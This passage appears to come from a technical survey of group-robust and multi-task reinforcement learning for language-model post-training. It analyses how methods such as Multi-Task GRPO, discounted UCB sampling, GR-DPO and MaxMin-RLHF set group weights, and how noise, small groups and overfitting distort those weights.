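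The formula comes from a small max-min problem solved at each step. Given weights $z$, the policy player looks for the direction $d$ that does most for the weighted tasks, with a penalty of $\tfrac12\|d\|^2$ on long steps. The best direction is the weighted gradient $d = \sum_k z_k \nabla J_k$. Substituting this back leaves the weight player to minimise

$$\tfrac12 \Big\| \sum_k z_k \nabla J_k \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k J_k.$$

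The derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $\nabla J_k \cdot d + \lambda J_k$. To first order, the first term equals the improvement in task $k$ from the next update, divided by the learning rate. The algorithm measures that improvement directly, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for every task. When $\lambda$ is very small, the weights settle where all the weighted tasks improve at the same rate. When $\lambda$ is large, the rule approaches strict worst-task training again.

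This algorithm is closely related to the control methods of the previous section. A task's improvements over a run add up to roughly its total progress since the start, and the difference between two tasks' progress equals their current gap plus a constant. The improvement term therefore acts much like proportional control, while the reward term is the integral control that was already there. The match is loose because the algorithm measures improvement on the GRPO objective, clips it for stability and passes it through the softmax.

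### Prompts that give no gradient

GRPO rates each response by its advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. When all of a prompt's responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Such prompts were much more common for ARC than for Zebra, so ARC had less influence on the model than its weight suggested.

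Ramesh and colleagues measured the difference by running their reweighting rule without correcting for these prompts. ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 45% of the prompts that produced a gradient. If sampling followed the weights, an ARC prompt produced a gradient about a fifth as often as a prompt from the other tasks.

This can make the weights overcorrect. ARC improves more slowly than expected from its weight, so its reward stays low and the rule raises its weight further, leaving fewer sampled prompts for the other tasks. A similar fault in engineering is integrator windup, in which a controller keeps increasing its setting because the equipment can't deliver the required output.

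Compared with plain GRPO, reweighting alone raised worst-task accuracy from 30.3% to 41.9% but cut average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. Since there were three tasks, the average of the two higher accuracies must have fallen from about 63% to about 45%, and this drop accounts for much of the narrower gap between tasks.

### Why the GRPO loss is a poor score

Multi-Task GRPO sets its weights from actual rewards because the GRPO objective doesn't distinguish total failure from total success. The objective doesn't distinguish the success rates in between either. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the eight advantages sum to zero. They also sum to zero with six correct responses, because the mean is subtracted. When the policy hasn't changed since it produced the responses, the GRPO objective is therefore zero at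 any success rate, apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The objective still has a useful gradient, but its value gives almost no information about how well the model does on the task.

The change in the objective after an update is more informative, since it measures how far the policy has shifted toward the better responses. But a task the policy can't learn and one it has already learned both show no improvement, so the reward term $\lambda J_k$ is needed to distinguish them.

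*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* scores its difficulty groups by GRPO loss, including the drift penalty. In its main runs, the weight moved toward prompts of intermediate or low difficulty, for which at least one of eight responses was correct in roughly 60% to 90% of recent checks. Weighting by accuracy would have favoured the prompts the model never solved. The method still beat plain GRPO on most benchmarks, so these weights may be useful for learning, but the result isn't evidence that the method identified the worst group.

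The same paper gives a second example of collapse, from a small test on mathematics problems. A class-based version of group DRO concentrated its weight on about 12 groups and reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.7%, compared with 33.9% for plain GRPO. A version that based its weights on smoothed scores kept them spread over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%, only 1.9 points above the class-based version.

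### The ratio-preserving sampler

Multi-Task GRPO addresses this with the sampler described earlier, which applies the weights to the prompts that remain after filtering. In each round, the sampler generates responses for three times as many prompts as the batch needs. If some tasks are still short of their targets, the next round draws prompts in proportion to each task's shortfall and the rate at which its prompts are usually filtered out.

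Ramesh and colleagues allow up to ten extra rounds in the three-task experiment and two in the nine-task one. They cap the oversampling factor at five, which fully compensates only tasks where at least a fifth of the prompts are useful. If the rounds run out, surplus prompts from other tasks can fill the remaining places. The sampler controls only the number of useful prompts, so their gradients may still differ in size.

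In another test, Ramesh and colleagues kept the filtering and the extra rounds but stopped enforcing the task shares. ARC's average weight rose from 0.43 to 0.63, but its share of the batch fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.4%. The weight rose in response to ARC's lost influence, but not enough to make up for it.

The table compares the parts in the three-task experiment. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that also discards zero-gradient prompts and draws extra ones, but doesn't control which tasks the remaining prompts come from.

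| Method | Task weights | Zero-gradient prompts | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | Kept | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Reweighting alone | Adaptive | Kept | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | Equal | Removed, task shares vary | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Sampler alone | Equal | Removed, task shares enforced | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Combining adaptive weights with the sampler raised worst-task accuracy to 58.8% at $\lambda = 0.25$, 28.5 points above GRPO. Most of that gain was available without adaptive weights, which added 4.2 points to the sampler alone. DAPO gained 22.3 points over GRPO, though it also changes how GRPO clips large updates. Each task has 200 test questions, so an accuracy near 59% has a standard error of up to 3.5 points from the choice of questions. The lead over GRPO is well beyond that, but the benefit of adding adaptive weights to the sampler is less certain.

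The extra rounds made each step take 727 seconds, about 10% longer than DAPO's 659. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the method still reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO.

On nine tasks, which were easy, medium and hard versions of the same puzzles, raising $\lambda$ improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average. The highest accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, about 6 points above DAPO. The gap was larger for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, which scored 37.6% on its worst task, compared with 25.0% for DAPO.

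A simpler fix worked nearly as well in one setting. Ramesh and colleagues kept the reward as the only score and added a pull toward equal weights, which shrinks each logit by a small fraction $\eta$. In a two-task version of this rule with a lasting reward gap of 0.4, the better task ends up with about 4% of the weight when $\eta = 0.01$, but only about 0.01% when $\eta = 10^{-5}$. The run in which Countdown was neglected used $\eta = 10^{-5}$.

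With $\eta = 0.01$, the three-task run was stable, matched the improvement-based method on worst-task accuracy and beat it on average accuracy. Much of that advantage came from Countdown, while the improvement-based method did better on ARC. On nine tasks, the same setting gave lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO.
Reducing $\eta$ to 0.0005 beat DAPO but not the improvement-based method at its larger values of $\lambda$. This simple fix can therefore prevent collapse, but the right $\eta$ depends on the tasks.

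### How often the worst group changes

Overcorrection from long memory matters only if the worst group changes during training. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted these changes in three kinds of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They smoothed each data source's loss or reward over time before deciding which source was worst.

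| Training method | Mean changes per 1,000 steps | Range across experiments | Average steps between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 3 to 124 | 24 |
| DPO | 31 | 13 to 53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 20 | 0 to 32 | 50 |

Some of these changes in the worst group may be noise. In a typical DPO run, the largest one-step change in a source's smoothed loss was 0.15, enough to reorder sources with similar losses. The number of changes counted also depends on how much the losses are smoothed first.

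For a method that accumulates past losses, how long each group stays worst matters more than how often the worst group changes. In the earlier example, with a loss gap of 0.14 and a weight step size of 0.1, one group's weight moves between 0.50 and 0.61 if two groups trade places every 32 steps. The weights lag but are never far off. If one group stays worst for 300 steps, the damage is much greater because it takes another 300 steps to undo. The counts of changes don't show how much the length of these periods varied.

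### A benchmark that follows the worst group

The standard convergence proofs can overlook this lag because they compare the weight player with the best single group over the whole run. Zang and colleagues use a stricter measure, which they call dynamic minimax regret. If $L_g(\theta^t)$ is group $g$'s expected loss at step $t$ and $V$ is the lowest worst-group loss any policy can reach, the two measures are

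$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \max_g \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_g(\theta^t) - TV, \qquad R_{\text{dynamic}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_g L_g(\theta^t) - TV.$$

The fixed and dynamic measures differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Suppose a model alternates between two settings, one with losses of 1 and 0 for groups A and B, the other with losses of 0 and 1. Each group's loss averages 0.5, so the first part of the fixed measure is 0.5 per step. But at every step one of the groups has a loss of 1, so the first part of the dynamic measure is 1 per step. If another policy could hold both groups at 0.5, the fixed regret would be zero and the dynamic regret would be 0.5 per step.

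No policy has a worst-group loss below $V$, so every step adds zero or more to the dynamic regret, and good steps can't cancel bad ones. A checkpoint picked at random from the run therefore has an expected worst-group loss of exactly $V + R_{\text{dynamic}}/T$. Fixed regret gives no such guarantee for individual checkpoints. Low dynamic regret still doesn't rule out a bad final step.

The term "dynamic regret" comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing losses. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) explains that a fixed benchmark can be too optimistic when the losses change. It also notes that in the worst case no algorithm can make dynamic regret grow more slowly than the number of steps unless the changes are limited. In training, the policy's learning rate limits them. If gradients have length at most $G$ and the learning rate is $\gamma$,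 no group's expected loss can change by more than $\gamma G^2$ in one step.

### The discounted sampler

Zang and colleagues' algorithm, DUCB-OGD, combines ordinary gradient descent for the policy with a discounted upper-confidence-bound sampler for the data. The basic version samples one source per step and measures the loss only on that source's batch, so its loss estimates for the other sources gradually go out of date.

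For each source $g$, the sampler keeps a discounted average $\hat{L}_g$ of past losses and an effective sample size $N_g$. Each step multiplies the influence of old observations by a factor $\beta$ slightly below 1, and a new draw adds one to its source's $N_g$. After trying every source once, the sampler picks the one with the largest value of

$$\hat{L}_g + 2C\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \log H}{N_g}}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\beta},$$

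where $C$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows while a source goes unsampled, so even a source that recently looked easy gets another check. With $\beta = 0.98$, about 34 steps without a draw halve $N_g$ and raise the bonus by 41%.

The theory sets $\beta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ sources and $T$ steps. With three sources and 1,000 steps, $H$ is about 55, so observations more than a few times 55 steps old hardly count. Accumulated losses therefore don't take long to offset.

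However, the bonus in the theory is large. With $\alpha = 1$ and the same three sources, if one source's loss stays above the other two by a tenth of the possible range, the formula gives it only about 37% of the draws, compared with 33% under equal sampling. A stronger response requires a smaller bonus than the proof uses.

The analysis divides the regret into two parts. The first compares the policy's loss on each selected source with the loss of the best worst-group policy on that source. The second is the gap between the current worst source's loss and the selected source's loss. A higher learning rate helps with the first part, until steps become too large, but makes the losses move faster and so increases the second. With convex losses, the best compromise is a learning rate of order $K^{-1/4}T^{-3/4}$, which gives a total regret of order

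$$K^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

up to logarithms. The average error per step falls as $(K/T)^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps, compared with four for the usual bounds on fixed regret. Zang and colleagues also state a matching lower bound for any algorithm that sees only fresh batches from the sources it selects. It applies to the sum of the two parts, which can exceed the dynamic regret itself, so it doesn't by itself show that dynamic regret has to be this large.

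They present the result as a guarantee that can also emphasise later steps. The emphasis is mild, because the theorem only covers discounts so weak that the first step still counts about 37% as much as the last.

Regret can grow more slowly when the method has more information about the losses. *Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions* (Zang, Turkcan and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same regret for choosing which data to collect and label. Its method stores every example and tests the current model on the stored examples before choosing the next source. The regret grows as $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, but each step takes more computation as the store grows. The stored losses can also look too low because the model has already trained on those examples, so the analysis must allow for this separately. In a test with three traffic cameras, detection precision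 on the worst camera was 61.7 with this method and 57.0 with random selection.

### What the discounted sampler changed in training

In practice, Zang and colleagues add random variation to the bonus so that a batch can contain several sources. This avoids large batches from a single source, which might make the model forget the others. They also sample more evenly early in training and replace the simple moving average with a double one,

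$$2\,\mathrm{EMA}(x) - \mathrm{EMA}(\mathrm{EMA}(x)),$$

where EMA is an exponential moving average. A simple average lags behind a steady trend by a fixed amount, and averaging again doubles the lag, so the subtraction removes it. Like optimistic updates, the double average extrapolates from recent changes.

One GRPO run shows the benefit of a shorter memory. ARC's reward was higher than Countdown's at first but lower later. The discounted sampler moved toward ARC soon after the change. EXP3, which relies on accumulated rewards, kept favouring Countdown until the later observations outweighed the earlier ones. This delay is expected when losses accumulate, but Zang and colleagues chose the run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

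In seven of the GRPO cases, both samplers used the reward as their score. The discounted sampler had higher worst-source accuracy in all seven, by 0.1 to 5.8 points. The two methods also explore differently, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

The DPO data came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences about model responses. The three sources were its code, multilingual and STEM prompts. For two models, the table gives the lowest accuracy on any source. AutoMixAlign compares each source with a specialist model trained on that source alone.

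| Sampling method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 76.76% | 73.79% |
| Fixed weights | 75.00% | 80.24% |
| EXP3 | 77.78% | 71.37% |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 78.19% | 74.22% |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 80.25% | 77.37% |
| Discounted sampler | 79.33% | 77.42% |

On Qwen, the resampling version of AutoMixAlign beat the discounted sampler by about 0.9 points, but it needed three additional specialist models. The discounted sampler took 21.94 seconds per step, almost the same as the 21.90 seconds for equal sampling.

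On Llama, fixed weights beat every adaptive method. Zang and colleagues set these weights from each source's loss after 100 steps of ordinary training. The same procedure was the worst of the six methods on Qwen. EXP3 used estimated excess losses here while the discounted sampler used ordinary losses, so comparing the two tests memory less directly than the GRPO comparison does.

The Qwen figures for equal sampling and the discounted sampler are averages over three matched runs. The discounted sampler scored higher in all three, with an average gain of 2.57 points and a standard deviation of 1.04. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about zero to 5.2 points, so the evidence for an improvement is fairly good, but its size is uncertain. Average accuracy also rose, from 80.53% with equal sampling to 81.59% with the discounted sampler.

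Zang and colleagues also compare their discounted sampler with a version of Multi-Task GRPO that uses only its reward-and-improvement score and leaves out the filtering of zero-gradient prompts. In Ramesh and colleagues' own tests, that filtering accounts for much of the full method's gain. The lower results of the version without filtering therefore don't show that the discounted sampler is better than the full method.

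### From tasks to groups of people

In nearly all this evidence, the groups are tasks or data sources. HelpSteer3 records people's preferences, but the experiment divides them by subject rather than by who expressed them. The switching counts therefore don't show how often the worst-served country or community would change.

Long memory should also matter when the groups are people rather than tasks, since the delay depends only on the loss gaps and the update rule. But the worst group may change for different reasons. When the prompt names the group, groups of people can behave much like tasks, with one catching up while another stalls. When the prompt doesn't name the group and the groups want opposite answers, putting extra weight on one raises the other's loss, so the reweighting changes which group is worst.

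Frequent switching may even be useful in that case. If the policy moves only a little at each step, training on whichever group is currently worse keeps it close to the worst-group solution, and the share of steps spent on each group acts as its weight. In the earlier example of a slightly divided minority, the minority needs a weight of about 0.56, which a sampler could supply by choosing it in 56% of steps. The sampler must react quickly compared with the policy, however. If its scores are 50 steps old, the policy can overshoot before the sampler switches.

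Zero-gradient prompts are less of a concern in DPO, where the gradient is nearly the largest possible for a badly misjudged pair and small for a well-fitted one. A failing group therefore doesn't lose its influence as ARC did. The problem can return in GRPO if a preference model supplies the rewards and rates all the responses to a prompt equally.

The improvement score is harder to transfer to preference training. Multi-Task GRPO relies on answers that a program can check, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how it behaves without such checks. With preference data, a group may stop improving because training has neglected it or because its members disagree with one another. The score raises the group's weight in both cases, but only a neglected group can benefit much from it.

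## How noisy scores and small groups disturb the weights

A group's score during training is estimated from a limited number of preference pairs. If the estimate is too high by chance, the group's weight rises and the policy changes in response to an error. More pairs reduce this noise but don't remove disagreement among the group's own members. Scores for small groups are the noisiest because these groups supply the fewest pairs, and the usual correction for their size adds to the noise.

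### The worst of several noisy estimates

Suppose $K$ groups have the same true loss, and each measured loss has an independent, normally distributed error $\epsilon_g$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest is too high on average, because picking the largest favours positive errors. Let $M$ be the largest error. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda \mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda M}\big] \le \sum_g \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \epsilon_g}\big] = K e^{\lambda^2 \sigma^2 / 2}.$$

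The first step uses the convexity of the exponential, and the second holds because one term of a positive sum can't exceed the whole sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2 \ln K}/\sigma$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

This is close to the true value when $K$ is very large, but well above it for the number of groups in most preference data.

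| Groups | Average error of the apparent worst | $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.79σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |

Suppose five groups all have a true loss of 0.60, and losses on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 16 pairs per group in each batch, the standard error $\sigma$ of a group's measured loss is 0.1, and the highest of the five measured losses averages about 0.72. If every batch uses fresh pairs, the group that appears worst changes from one batch to the next four times out of five.

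Unequal sizes skew this further. If one of the five groups has only 4 pairs, its error has twice the standard deviation. It then looks worst in about 31% of batches, compared with 17% for each of the others. (It also looks best in 31% of them.)

The same bias affects evaluation. In the country survey, Ramesh and colleagues set aside 10% of the data for testing, which is about 31 items for China and 71 for Japan. If the model's true accuracy were 75% in all five countries, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 68%. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this error if the runs share a test set, although the error affects the compared methods similarly.

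A hard switch to the worst group depends directly on the maximum of the noisy group scores. Multiplicative weights instead add each group's own error to the log of its weight. These errors average out to zero, but the weights can fluctuate widely before that happens.

### One draw from a small group

GR-DPO multiplies each sampled loss by $N/N_g$ before it updates the weights. Let $s = N_g/N$ be the group's share of the data, and let its losses on single pairs have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. In each step, the log of the group's weight before rescaling grows by $X = \eta\ell/s$ with probability $s$, and otherwise by nothing. So

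$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \eta\mu, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X) = \eta^2\Big(\frac{\mu^2 + v}{s} - \mu^2\Big).$$

When each sampled loss is divided by the group's share of the data, $s$, the mean of the estimate doesn't depend on $s$, but its variance grows roughly as $1/s$. For a group with 5% of the data, each loss is multiplied by 20. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, a single sampled loss of 0.693 multiplies the group's weight by $e^{1.386} = 4$, which raises a weight of 0.50 to 0.80 after rescaling.

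Most of this variance comes from whether the algorithm draws the group, not from differences in loss between pairs. If every pair has a loss of 0.693, then $v = 0$, but the increment still has a standard deviation of 0.30 and a mean of only 0.07.

Suppose there are two groups, with 5% and 95% of the data, equal starting weights and this same constant loss. In 100 steps, the small group should be drawn five times on average. Its weight ends at 0.50 if it is drawn five times, 0.05 if three and 0.95 if seven. In about half of all such runs, the count is at least two away from five, so one group ends with about 95% of the weight or more even though both have the same loss. In real training, the policy would first move in the wrong direction, and then the neglected group's loss would rise and pull its weight back.

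A smaller step size makes the weights fluctuate less, but it doesn't make a true loss gap easier to distinguish from noise. In this example, a gap of $\Delta$ shifts the log-ratio by about $\eta\Delta T$ over $T$ steps, and noise shifts it by about $3.18\,\eta\sqrt{T}$. Both shifts are proportional to $\eta$, so their ratio doesn't depend on the step size. With a gap of 0.1, the gap's effect takes about 1,000 steps to match one standard deviation of the noise. Averaging 64 pairs in each step would cut that to about 16 steps.

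The country survey is among the cases where noise disturbs the weights least. If its runs had drawn one pair per step and the loss had stayed at its starting value, random draws alone would have changed China's weight by roughly 20% to 25% over 4,000 steps.

Sampling the two groups equally often would also help, because it would reduce the standard deviation of one step's change in the log-ratio from 0.32 to 0.14. At least for the weights, this calculation is evidence against Ramesh and colleagues' view that proportional sampling is more stable.

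### Groups that the sampler rarely draws

The variance formula for EXP3 is the same, except that the current sampling probability $q$ replaces the fixed share $s$. This adds another feedback loop, because a group that loses weight is sampled less often and gets a larger correction when it is sampled. Suppose one of four tasks has a weight of 0.01. With $\eta = 0.1$, a single loss of 0.693 multiplies that weight by $e^{6.93}$, or about 1,000, which brings it to 0.91 after normalization.

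Spreading a fifth of the sampling probability equally over the four tasks prevents the worst of this. The same task then has a 5.8% chance of being drawn, and one draw raises its weight only to 0.03. The drawback is that a fifth of the draws don't depend on the scores.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) reports that plain EXP3 made its experiments hard to evaluate reliably. EXP3's regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ on average, but the variance of that regret can be of order $T^2$. Its standard deviation can therefore be proportional to the length of the run, with lucky runs offsetting bad ones in the average. The experiments instead used EXP3P, a variant whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability, and averaged the policy's gradient over ten examples per step.

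Zhang and colleagues add a constant $\gamma$ to EXP3's divisor, which can heavily bias the estimate for a rarely drawn group. When the probability of drawing the group is $q = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, the largest multiplier falls from 100 to 20, but the estimate averages only a fifth of the true value. Estimating the loss itself this way would make rarely drawn groups look better than they are. If losses lie between 0 and 1, applying the correction to one minus the loss makes these groups look worse instead, so the sampler returns to them sooner.

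The existing guarantee for EXP3 with this constant assumes the algorithm observes the chosen option's loss exactly. In group DRO it observes the loss on one random example, so Zhang and colleagues had to extend the proof to cover noise from the choice of example as well as the choice of group.

### Noise in the policy updates

The weights also determine how much noise reaches the policy. If gradients on single pairs are about equally variable in every group, a weighted average over $N$ pairs is as noisy as a plain average over

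$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\sum_g w_g^2 / s_g}$$

pairs. Consider 1,000 pairs, 50 of them from a minority. When the weights match the data shares, the effective number is 1,000. With half the weight on the minority it is 190, and with 90% it is 62.

Resampling replaces this extra variance with repetition. In 1,000 draws with half the weight on the minority, each of its 50 pairs appears about ten times, while each majority pair appears about once every 2,000 draws. At a weight of 0.9, each minority pair appears 18 times. Either way, the policy depends heavily on 50 judgements and their accidental features.

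### Overfitting

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that this dependence could defeat the purpose of group DRO. They trained large networks on three tasks: recognising waterbirds, identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives group DRO's accuracy on the worst group.

| Task | Examples in smallest group | Training | Test | Test with early stopping |
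|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 100.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 | 100.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 1,521 | 99.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Once a network fits every training example, all groups have almost zero training loss, so reweighting has almost no effect. On the hair-colour task, group DRO's test result was identical to that of ordinary training. Early stopping, a form of regularisation, kept the networks from memorising the data, but it had to be combined with reweighting. Ordinary training with early stopping scored 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0% on the worst group.

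Even with a strong penalty on large parameters, which limits memorisation, the smallest waterbird group's test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. After the policy has seen a small group's examples many times, the training score therefore overstates how well it serves that group, and the weights can shift away from the group while its members outside the training set are still badly served. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of examples and $C$ is a constant to tune. This adds ten times as much to the loss of a group of 56 as to that of a group of 5,600.

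Ramesh and colleagues compared IPO with its group-robust version on synthetic data with 300 comparisons and two equally large groups. In one setting, where both groups had the same features, the robust version had a lower worst-group validation loss but chose responses with lower true reward for the worst-served group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Memorising the training pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the loss that improved was measured on held-out pairs. Part of the problem may be that the IPO loss is an imperfect guide to reward. The robust version of DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error in the same setting.

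### When a learned reward model supplies the score

Noise from small batches averages out over a run, but error in a reward model persists because the same model scores every response throughout. MaxMin-RLHF, the method by Chakraborty and colleagues, depends on several reward models.

The method first sorts users into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. This form of expectation-maximisation needs no group labels. Each step of policy training then estimates the average reward under each model, puts all the weight on the group with the lowest current estimate, and uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise that group's reward.

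In a small test with GPT-2 writing film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. A single reward model was trained on preferences from two groups of users, mixed in different proportions. Its accuracy on the minority fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 42.0% when the majority was ten times larger, while its accuracy on the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. The next table gives the trained policies' win rates against the original model for whichever group did worse.

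| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF learned from 30 users in each group. It leads the single reward model with equal groups by 0.8 to 5.5 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of around 7 points. The test also doesn't show what happens to MaxMin-RLHF when one group is small.

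Rewards from different models are also not directly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 0.5 to all of one model's rewards leaves its fit to the data unchanged, but it can change which group is worst. If two groups have average rewards of 1.0 and 1.2, adding 0.5 to the first makes the second the worst. MaxMin-RLHF's published algorithm has no step that sets these offsets. Subtracting each model's average reward on the reference policy's responses would set them, but the method would then compare how much each group's reward has improved since the start of training, rather than its level.

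A small group's reward model also has the largest errors. If it scores the group's responses too low, the rule for selecting the worst-scoring group keeps selecting that one, and PPO keeps raising the scores from the least reliable reward model, even where those scores are wrong. If it scores them too high, the group appears well served and is not selected.

### Testing MaxMin-RLHF on smaller minorities

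Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by shrinking the minority group. Their alternative assumes that groups share some tastes. It learns a few traits from everyone's data and represents each group's reward as a mixture of those traits, so it learns only the mixing proportions for each group rather than a separate reward model.

One task again used film reviews and GPT-2. The majority wanted brevity, and the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The other task used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority put the remaining 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on step-by-step Socratic explanation. The table shows the minority's average score, computed from the known preferences rather than the learned reward models.

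| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On reviews, MaxMin-RLHF's score falls steadily as the minority shrinks, and the shared version's score falls less. The pattern is less regular on mathematics, where MaxMin-RLHF does worst at 5%. Its majority score is also highest there, at 0.687, which is consistent with the policy following the majority because the minority's reward model was poor. But MaxMin-RLHF does better at 1% than at 5%, which a pure sample-size effect wouldn't produce, so chance differences between runs probably matter too.

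Separate reward models served the mathematics minority better than shared ones at 15% and 20%, because once a group has enough data of its own, sharing with other groups can pull its reward model toward common preferences.

In a third task, based on dialogues with an assistant, the minority wasn't the group with the lowest reward. Sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 at a 1% share, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Win rates changed by only one or two points.

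In the shared version, a small group needs less data to estimate its few mixing proportions than to fit an entire reward model. But one lemma bounds every group's reward error by a quantity that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however few comparisons the group itself supplied. This bound can't hold in general, because the mixing proportions of a group with no comparisons are completely undetermined.

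Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how much data is enough to identify the true worst group. The amount grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between groups in the entropy of their ideal policies, or how widely each policy spreads probability over responses. Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that the group with the lowest reward also has the highest entropy. But adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its average reward without changing its ideal policy, so the result needs some rule that makes rewards comparable between groups.

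### What noise reduction costs

The simplest remedy is to sample more pairs from each group at every step; four times as many pairs halves the noise. Including every group in every batch also removes the randomness in which group is sampled, leaving only the variation between pairs. However, training then goes through a small group's data sooner, which brings back the risk of overfitting.

Another remedy, which takes almost no extra computation, is to subtract a running average of the overall loss from each sampled loss. This leaves the average movement of the log-ratios unchanged, because adding a constant to every group's loss has no effect when the algorithm updates all the weights together. When only the drawn group's weight changes, a constant does affect the update, and subtracting the average removes most of the $\mu^2$ term from the variance. In the 5% example, the variance falls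 by about five sixths if losses on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average must come from earlier steps, or it introduces a small bias.

Smoothing averages each group's recent losses before they affect the weights. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses it in supervised fine-tuning of a model that labels passages in messages between patients and clinicians by their purpose. The nine groups range from 26 to 930 labelled passages. Each batch has three sentences, so most groups are missing from most steps.

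Their smoothed loss is $(1-\rho)$ times the old value plus $\rho$ times the new one, and a missing group keeps its old value. They lower $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.03 during training. If the true loss is steady, smoothing cuts the standard deviation of the estimate to 42% of its raw value at first and to 12% by the end. But the average age of the information grows from about 2 observations to 32, which for the rarest group is more than one full pass through the data.

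In this test, ordinary group DRO did worse than plain fine-tuning on the three smaller Llama models. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was lower by an average of 1.91 points for the nine main labels and 1.64 for their subdivisions. Fodeh and colleagues' method improved on plain fine-tuning at all four model sizes, but smoothing may account for only part of the gain because the method also makes the weights sparse and limits their effect. Its weight update is biased against rare groups because a group missing from a batch receives no increase in that step, with no correction for how rarely it appears. A rare group therefore needs a much higher loss than a common one to gain weight at the same rate.

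How much smoothing the losses helps depends on the rule for updating the weights. When weights depend only on current losses, smoother losses give steadier weights. Multiplicative weights already sum the losses over time, and if every group is measured at each step, the sum of smoothed losses is nearly the same as the sum of raw ones, slightly delayed. Smoothing then removes sudden jumps in the weights but leaves their slow wandering.

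Confidence bounds account for uncertainty directly and can shift a group's estimate up or down. A cautious estimate assumes that a poorly measured group is worse off than it looks, as Sagawa and colleagues' $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ term does. This protects small groups from neglect but gives the noisiest scores more influence. Mukherjee and colleagues' version also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward, which steers the policy away from responses that the data covers poorly. Because the penalty is the same for every group, it doesn't change which group looks worst.

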